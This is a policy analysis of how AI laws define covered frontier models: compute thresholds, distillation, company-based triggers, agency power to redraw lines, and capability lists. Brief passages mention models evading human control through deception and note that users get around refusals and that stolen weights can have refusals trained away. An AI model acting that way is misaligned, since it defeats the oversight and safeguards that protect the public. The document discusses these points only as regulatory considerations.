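The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used in training. In July 2025, the European Commission explained how to calculate it in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Developers must count the original training run, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning, and the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by another model). They can estimate the total from their hardware or from the 6ND formula, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer above the line can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

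SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A company that builds each new model on the last one must therefore include the earlier compute in the new model's total.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, has similar wording but a drafting problem. It counts compute for "other substantial modification" of a model, but elsewhere defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training compute. The definition is also circular, because whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on compute from modifications that only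 a frontier model can undergo. A court could probably work around this, but the sponsors would do better to fix it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November, so the draft is no longer the latest federal text.

Neither American text mentions synthetic data. A regulator could argue that generating it is part of training, since the list in each text begins with a form of "include" and so may not be complete. A developer would reply that the data existed before the training run began.

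| | EU AI Act, with 2025 guidelines | California SB 53 (enacted) | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25, which the developer can contest | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Original run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Modification by another company | Modifier takes on duties above one third of the original compute | Unclear | Not added to the original developer's total; unclear for the modifier |

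The last row matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modified the example model would become responsible for the modified model only if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations for further training, or about 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* dealt with the same problem by combining a compute threshold for fine-tuning with a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The June draft has no such test. It counts only changes that "the developer of such model applies to such model", so another company's work doesn't raise the original developer's total. But a company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold has arguably "trained" a frontier model itself.

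### The Claude models below 10^26

Kaplan and McCandlish, who wrote the 2020 paper on scaling, later helped found Anthropic. In December 2026, both gave evidence against the legal line that their research had made plausible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main training run.

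McCandlish discussed the legal consequences the same day, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a line at 10^26 alone could miss some capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

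Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer. Most of Anthropic's models fall below that line, but Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably were above it. Many of the duties, however, apply to each model separately. In the June draft, for example, "catastrophic risk" means only harm that results from a frontier model, so a developer would not have to assess that risk for a highly capable model at 9 × 10^25. A developer with no model above the line would not have to assess it for any model.

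The exclusion of models below the compute threshold was among the changes made to SB 53 to address opposition, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. The finding doesn't address the possibility that a leading company's frontier models would fall below the threshold, which happened in the law's first year.

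The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check the number. Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training runs from chip supplies and prices, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks several of them were below 10^26, which would make his guess for those models more than three times too high. A regulator with access to company records would get a more accurate number, but it would first have to know which companies to ask.

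The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. On chips that perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so that quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments that make the next model cheaper to train. A law that counts compute model by model generally leaves out these experiments.

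### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models and tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the compute needed after t years is:

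C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

On this estimate, the compute needed for the same capability falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, dropping below the EU's line after about 15 months. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a little over 14 months before Kaplan's disclosure. On the same estimate, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the signing needed only about 1.2 × 10^25 by the disclosure, so the law's threshold had become roughly eight times more permissive without being amended.

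The sixfold figure is an average and may not apply equally to runs of every size. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large runs much more than small ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, small developers gain less than the average suggests. The two-year figure is less certain than the one-year figure because it assumes that methods developed for the largest runs work just as well on a run one thirty-sixth the size.

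Nesov gives a more cautious example. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Reproducing it would still take 10^26 operations, right at the legal line. With the sixfold estimate, it would take half that, which is below the line.

The compute needed to reach a given ability falls over time, and how much this matters depends on what the law is for. If legislators want to watch the newest and strongest models, a fixed line can keep working for a while, because developers usually use the compute they save to train even better models. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, a fixed line can miss models that are just as dangerous but took less compute to train. SB 53 is partly about such abilities.

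### Distillation and compute spent after training

A developer can also get capability without repeating the training that originally produced it. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 answers, most of them from its reasoning model R1. One student, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, training that student on all of them once would take 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/6,000 of the EU line.

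Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, barely changes the result. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and producing text takes two operations per parameter, so generating the answers would have taken about 6 × 10^20 operations. The Alibaba model that the student started from adds perhaps 3.5 × 10^24, and the total is still well below 10^25. Training the teacher took far more compute than generating its answers, but the June draft leaves that training out because it counts the original run only for the model being assessed. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then any model trained on text from the public internet might also have to count the compute of every chatbot whose output had ended up there.

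Operators can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or run many copies and keep the best answer. The adapted setup that raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, added nothing to its training compute. A thousand copies of the 400-billion-parameter model, each writing 100 tokens a second for a month, would use about 2 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, and it would count under the American laws only if the output were used for further training.

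### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of compute lines in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations of each model to decide what precautions it needs. They argued that compute suits this job because a developer knows it in advance, can measure it cheaply, and finds it hard to reduce without making the model worse.

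Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, took the other side the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that existing fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed to small models that had overtaken much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out the year before and used about five times as much training compute by the 6ND formula. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, along with measures of risk other than compute.

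Hooker was right about fixed compute thresholds, and the evidence from 2026 is stronger than what she had. The Claude models Kaplan described aren't open to the objection a defender of thresholds could raise in 2024, that the small models Hooker cited were overtaking mediocre large ones, well behind the frontier. The Claude models also undercut Heim and Koessler's point that reducing compute makes a model worse, at least for a company that is finding better methods quickly.

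Training compute can still serve as a first filter, but at a lower threshold. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some paperwork and an evaluation clears it, whereas a dangerous model that it misses may not be evaluated at all. The threshold should therefore err toward catching too many models, and 10^26 no longer does. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more suitable, although Anthropic hasn't revealed how far below 10^26 its models went. Compute still matters. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the strongest models may well remain above 10^26.

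Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a screening test, and few of the current texts use it quite that way. The EU comes closest, since a developer can contest the presumption. SB 53 requires no further evaluation of whether a model above the line belongs there, so compute nearly settles which models are covered, and revenue determines how heavy the duties are. The Sanders-Casar bill would attach severe consequences to a screening test, making companies stop work at 10^25 and imposing prison terms for violations.

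OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, the same score that Kaplan's curves tracked in 2020. Loss reflects better methods as well as bigger runs, so using it would avoid some of the trouble with counting operations. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A legal limit on loss would therefore leave out that stage, which the compute laws at least count.

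### What a lower line would cover

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals, though he said he had no access to their figures.

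Two California bills would use the lower threshold, but neither has become law. AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would strengthen SB 53 and reduce its threshold to 10^25, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. SB 27, introduced at the same time, would limit how much of their compute the largest developers can devote to AI research. It would apply to companies that have trained a model above 10^25 and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*.

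Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, would cover many more models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These numbers rely partly on outside estimates of compute, and Kaplan reports that such estimates have typically been too high for Claude.

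Some of the additional models would be harmless by current standards. Llama 3.1, for example, is over the lower line, but much stronger models have been available for free for some time. The number of companies affected would grow much less than the number of models, because the same few developers train most of them. At the prices used above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which is more than a student or nearly any university group can afford. A company that can pay that much for one training run can also afford to write a safety report about it, but a pause or a criminal penalty at the same line would be much harder to justify.

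Lowering the threshold also helps only temporarily. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 adopted in January 2027 would be as weak by April 2028 as the 10^26 threshold was when it was replaced. The legislature would then have to lower it again or let an agency do so. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 originally gave the state's Attorney General a similar power, but legislators removed it to address opposition.

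## Covering companies, and letting an agency redraw the line

A legislature that doesn't want to keep lowering a compute threshold can attach the law's duties to the developer instead, because the leading AI companies change much more slowly than their models. Or it can let an agency change the threshold without a new statute.

### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

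One of their arguments is that counting operations is getting harder. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, running it may also count as training it. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the company uses it to train a successor below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the law covers the successor too. States could decide differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. A spending test avoids these questions, but accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research.

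Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from the company rather than any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a capable agent that lacks information about pathogens and a weaker model that has a good deal of it, and combine the two. A law that covers models one at a time could miss all of these dangers.

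They compare banks with drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one by one, since a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot that its developer hosts and keeps updating is more like the bank's product. The bank comparison works less well for open-weight models, because a developer has no more control over a downloaded model than a drug maker has over a pill it has sold.

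Events since 2025 have helped the case for covering companies. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American compute threshold, but if an eighth of the company's third-quarter computing spending went on research, that alone passed the sample spending threshold. A law with that trigger could then have covered its work on models of every size.

The sample wording brings back the old problem of comparing AI to human cognition. It defines the relevant research partly by the aim of building models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The comparison causes little trouble here because it applies to what a company is trying to build, and companies that spend $1 billion a year on such research usually tell their investors what they are aiming for.

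### Small companies, spin-offs and developers abroad

A spending test misses a small company with a dangerous model, and distillation makes this a practical worry. At the last section's chip prices, fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model would cost about $2,000 for anyone who already had the teacher model's answers and the free model the student was built from.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity regulation might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and that they have no "very good answer" for those models. They consider strict rules on who may own or use powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such rules would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They still think the leading companies would need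 special rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. That is a fair defence of a company trigger, but a law about biological weapons would also need another trigger.

A large developer could also split itself into companies that each spend less than the limit. Courts and regulators have long dealt with such splits. Bank regulators ask who controls a company, and labour law can treat several firms as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tests to work even better for AI, because there are so few frontier companies that a sham split would be obvious.

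The current texts cover a developer's affiliates, but imperfectly. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute. On a literal reading, two sister companies could each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model, and neither would be a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July 2026, defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or stands in a similar relation to it. That seems to leave out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. Both gaps are easy to fix. An independent spin-off is harder to cover, because the researchers who leave to start it take their knowledge with them, but the new company has no revenue or spending record.

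Developers abroad are difficult to reach with any trigger, because a fine has little effect on a company with no assets in the country that imposes it. The FRONTIER Act would apply to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. The EU's law is tied to the product instead. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those still in research before that point.

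A trigger based on a company's research spending is hard to check, because outsiders have even less information about a private company's research budget than about a training run. Companies can also stay under a dollar threshold more easily in countries where engineers and electricity are cheap.

### Pairing a compute line with money

American drafters have mostly combined the two approaches. Their laws and bills cover a company if it trains a large enough model, and its finances then determine how much it has to do. The California Legislature says it did this to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The June 2026 discussion draft sets the line for "large" developers at $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The FRONTIER Act dropped the draft's $50 million revenue floor for basic duties and added AI spending to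 the criteria for the higher tiers.

| Text | Who has basic duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations | Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft, 2 June 2026) | Developers of a model above 10^26, with more than $50 million in revenue | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
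| FRONTIER Act (introduced bill, text of 22 July 2026) | Developers of a model above 10^26 | "Large": more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

Under the FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers must publish reports on new models. Large developers also need a safety framework and an annual audit, and very large ones need continuing outside assessment. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill only partly does this, because a developer counts as large only if it meets a revenue test as well as a spending test.

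Few companies can spend $1 billion on AI without earning $50 million from something, so the revenue test mainly exempts research labs that have no product. For example, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 with nothing on sale. If a lab like that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the basic duties, however much it spent. Congress could fix this by deleting the revenue test and keeping the spending test.

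Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed trigger a sensible intermediate step, since the duties can cover the whole company once one of its models qualifies. But even a developer with $50 billion in revenue could avoid every duty in the three texts by keeping its models just below the compute threshold.

### How the EU adds and removes models

The EU's AI Act keeps a compute threshold but lets the European Commission make exceptions on either side of it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. A model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to have them.

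The 400-billion-parameter example model from the last section, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would be subject to the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* (text current to 27 July 2026). Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline may therefore fall before training ends, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

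When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this. It might show that the model scores far below the current leaders on standard tests, as a model of Llama 3.1's quality now would. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

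The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models equivalent to those above it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output (including biological sequences), benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the model's reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

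The Commission could use this power to cover a distilled model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, based on the model's test results. No American text in the table would let an agency do so. A model that was mediocre at everything except virology would be a harder case. The Commission could point to the mention of biological sequences, but the developer would reply that one skill doesn't make a model equivalent to the most advanced ones. The user counts are also a poor measure of danger, and they may miss people who download an open-weight model without registering.

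A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and can try again six months after a refusal. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 line through a "delegated act", a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. They normally have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.

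### Who can move the line in America

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal Senate bill of September 2025, reverses the European default by keeping the 10^26 line unless Congress acts. The Secretary of Energy can propose an entirely new definition of an advanced AI system, but it takes effect only if both chambers pass a joint resolution approving it and the resolution becomes law, which ordinarily requires the President's signature.

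California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by regulation, but only to "increase" them. The official is supposed to set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official would have no power to do.

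The sponsors may have been thinking of the opposite problem. Critics of California's SB 1047 complained that as chips got cheaper, ordinary companies would start crossing a fixed line. Both problems are real, so an agency needs to be able to move the line in either direction. The revised bill that Trahan outlined in November may deal with this.

### How long a federal rule takes

Even with that power, a federal agency would ordinarily have to go through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports several agencies' estimates of how long this takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years and the Department of Transportation at 1.5 years. A small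 change to a definition might take less time. Economically significant rules also need a White House review, which typically adds several months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024).

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months:

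| Delay | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait before a new FRONTIER Act threshold takes effect | about 6 | 3 times |
| Average Department of Transportation rule | 18 | 32 times |
| Maximum gap between FRONTIER Act threshold reviews | 24 | about 100 times |
| Average Food and Drug Administration rule | 42 | about 3,250 times |

The bottom row extends the trend much too far to be a forecast, and the numbers don't measure danger because METR's tasks are largely about software. But even the change in the 18-month row is large enough to be a problem. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would also fall about 15-fold in that time, more than the gap between the American and European thresholds.

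Agencies can sometimes move faster by skipping notice and comment for "good cause". A federal appeals court accepted this in 1992 for weekly limits on farm produce, because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also set deadlines or let a rule take effect before comments come in. Without such a provision, an agency that adjusted a compute threshold every few months would have to defend the faster process in court.

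### What the courts would allow

The end of *Chevron* deference has made agency definitions easier to challenge. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Bullock and colleagues give the example of the Energy Department's rule that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011, a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, whereas a judge would now decide which reading of "small" was better.

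*Loper Bright* matters less when Congress explicitly lets an agency set the definition. Federal pesticide law, for instance, defines a "pest" to include any organism that the agency's head declares to be one. The FRONTIER Act also explicitly grants the power to raise thresholds. But the power to change a threshold may not include the power to change what it measures. An agency that could update only a compute threshold might be unable to switch to benchmark scores when compute stopped being useful.

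The major questions doctrine makes such a switch riskier. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Bullock and colleagues imagine a licensing law under which the Commerce Department sets the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. In their example, the department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a powerful new kind of AI that needs little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised licensing on that basis.

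The non-delegation doctrine is less of an obstacle. It forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power, but the Supreme Court has required only that the statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Bullock and colleagues thought in 2024 that the Court might tighten this test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the existing test and upheld a federal telephone subsidy programme. A law that required an agency to cover the models most likely to cause mass casualties would probably meet the test.

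S. 2938 avoids all three challenges because a definition enacted by Congress is a statute, not an agency rule. This approach is slower, and Congress has not yet passed its first frontier AI law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock recommends clear statutory powers over reliance on broad rulemaking clauses, given how courts have recently treated such clauses. He was writing about audits, but the advice applies equally to definitions. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities. If Congress does so, the statute should expressly allow the agency to change the kind of test as well as the number.

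### Drug schedules as a precedent

American drug law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into schedules, and the Attorney General can add a drug by rule. Chemists got around the schedules by altering a molecule slightly and selling the new drug before the government could list it. In 1984 Congress allowed the Attorney General to schedule a substance temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". A temporary listing now expires after two years, or three if extended, unless the government completes the ordinary procedure.

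The defendants in *Touby v. United States* (1991) had made a designer drug called Euphoria, which the government had listed in this way. They argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument because the statute set out what he had to consider. So Congress can let an agency update a list within weeks, even when the penalty is prison. A frontier AI law could likewise let an agency change a threshold temporarily, with the change expiring unless the agency confirmed it through notice and comment.

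In 1986, Congress added a further safeguard, the analogue rule. It treats a drug intended for human consumption as though it were on the list if its chemical structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a listed drug. Prosecutors and defendants have argued about "substantially similar" ever since. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the rule was hopelessly vague, but required proof that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. New variants of fentanyl tested both the list and the analogue rule. They appeared so quickly that in 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily scheduled the whole family by its chemical structure, and Congress made that permanent in 2025.

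California nearly adopted an analogue rule for AI. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill dropped this clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The dropped clause would very likely have covered the Claude models that now fall below the line. But while a chemist applying the drug law can compare a new drug with a real listed one, developers had no known model at 10^26 operations to compare theirs with. Bullock and colleagues put the most capable models of 2024 at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A drafter who revived the clause could fix this by naming an existing model and a fixed set of tests.

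## Listing dangerous capabilities in the definition

A capability trigger covers any model that can do one of the dangerous things on a list, whether or not anyone has used it that way. It would cover a small model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, but not a huge model with no dangerous capabilities. To apply the trigger, someone has to find out what each model can do, and the law has to specify how capable a model must be before it is covered.

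### The dual-use definition of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American text to define advanced AI this way. The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with an ordinary large model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model is dual-use if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order lists three ways a model might do this:

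- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The words "such as" come before the list, so a model with some other dangerous skill could also qualify.

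The list had little effect on who had to report. The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and until it did, the compute thresholds applied. The department proposed a rule in September 2024, again based on compute, but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the rescission to 20 January 2025. A company could therefore work out its duties from its operation count, and rarely had reason to ask whether its model "substantially" helped a non-expert.

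### The Sanders-Casar precursor list

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, would make a system illegal if it had any one of the six precursor traits listed in the bill. Besides the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call. Reason reports that the list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources available, and it is hard to measure.

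The bill's list overlaps heavily with the one in Biden's executive order, but the order included deception only where it helps a model evade human control. As Roll Call describes it, the bill has no such limit. Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that beat leading professionals, deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and its training cost less than $150 in rented computing. A spam filter that keeps learning from its user's clicks arguably modifies its own functions.

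A court would probably find a way to exclude these. A precursor has to be something that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a defence lawyer would argue that bluffing at poker could not. But the jury would then have to predict the future of AI research to decide whether a program is legal.

According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. That is a better use for it, because a warning sign only prompts a closer look and so can be common among harmless systems. A trait that is enough by itself to send someone to prison should be rare among them.

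### Who tests, and what result is enough

Under Biden's order, companies had to give the government the results of their own red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, as printed in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets it. A criminal law would benefit from letting companies ask this, because they could get an answer before they risked prosecution.

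Someone also has to decide how capable a model must be to meet the definition, and neither Biden's list nor the precursor list sets a threshold. Anthropic has set a numerical threshold for AI-accelerated research in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed days later in its amended S-1 securities filing, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had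 observed.

A statute that sets a number would need to specify whether the capability must be expected or measured, since expectations are much easier to dispute than measurements. Anthropic's number also describes the progress of a whole company, so a court could not use it to decide which of the company's models had the forbidden capability.

The Sanders-Casar bill sets no numerical threshold for "automate." Reason accepts that it is debatable whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that a system that automates research meets the definition regardless of how much it accelerates it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If doing a quarter of the work counts as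 automation, the bill would already ban those systems.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects that reading of Anthropic's figures. He argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process, and that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at zero. He thinks regulators should concentrate on a closed loop in which AI improves AI without human involvement, which he considers a more tractable target than compute, superintelligence or harm. An inspector could check whether people still choose the experiments and approve the results. But this would be a rule about how a company runs its research, and a company could probably satisfy it by having one employee approve everything with little scrutiny.

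The law must also specify whether safeguards count. Biden's order counted only the underlying ability, so a model that refused dangerous requests still met the definition. This makes sense for a reporting duty, because users find ways around refusals and anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. But under a ban with the same definition, a hosted model with extensive virology knowledge that reliably refuses to help with pathogens would be as illegal as one that answers every question. The word "capacity" in the Sanders-Casar bill suggests the same result. It would be better to use underlying ability to decide which models the government examines, and to consider safeguards when deciding who may use them.

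### What "easily modified" covers

Sanders and Casar use almost the same phrase as Biden's order in their summary of 3 September, which covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, observes that drafters often reuse definitions in laws with very different goals, without seeing the assumptions in those definitions. The phrase had mild consequences in Biden's order because it was part of a reporting rule, but the summary uses it in a ban with prison terms.

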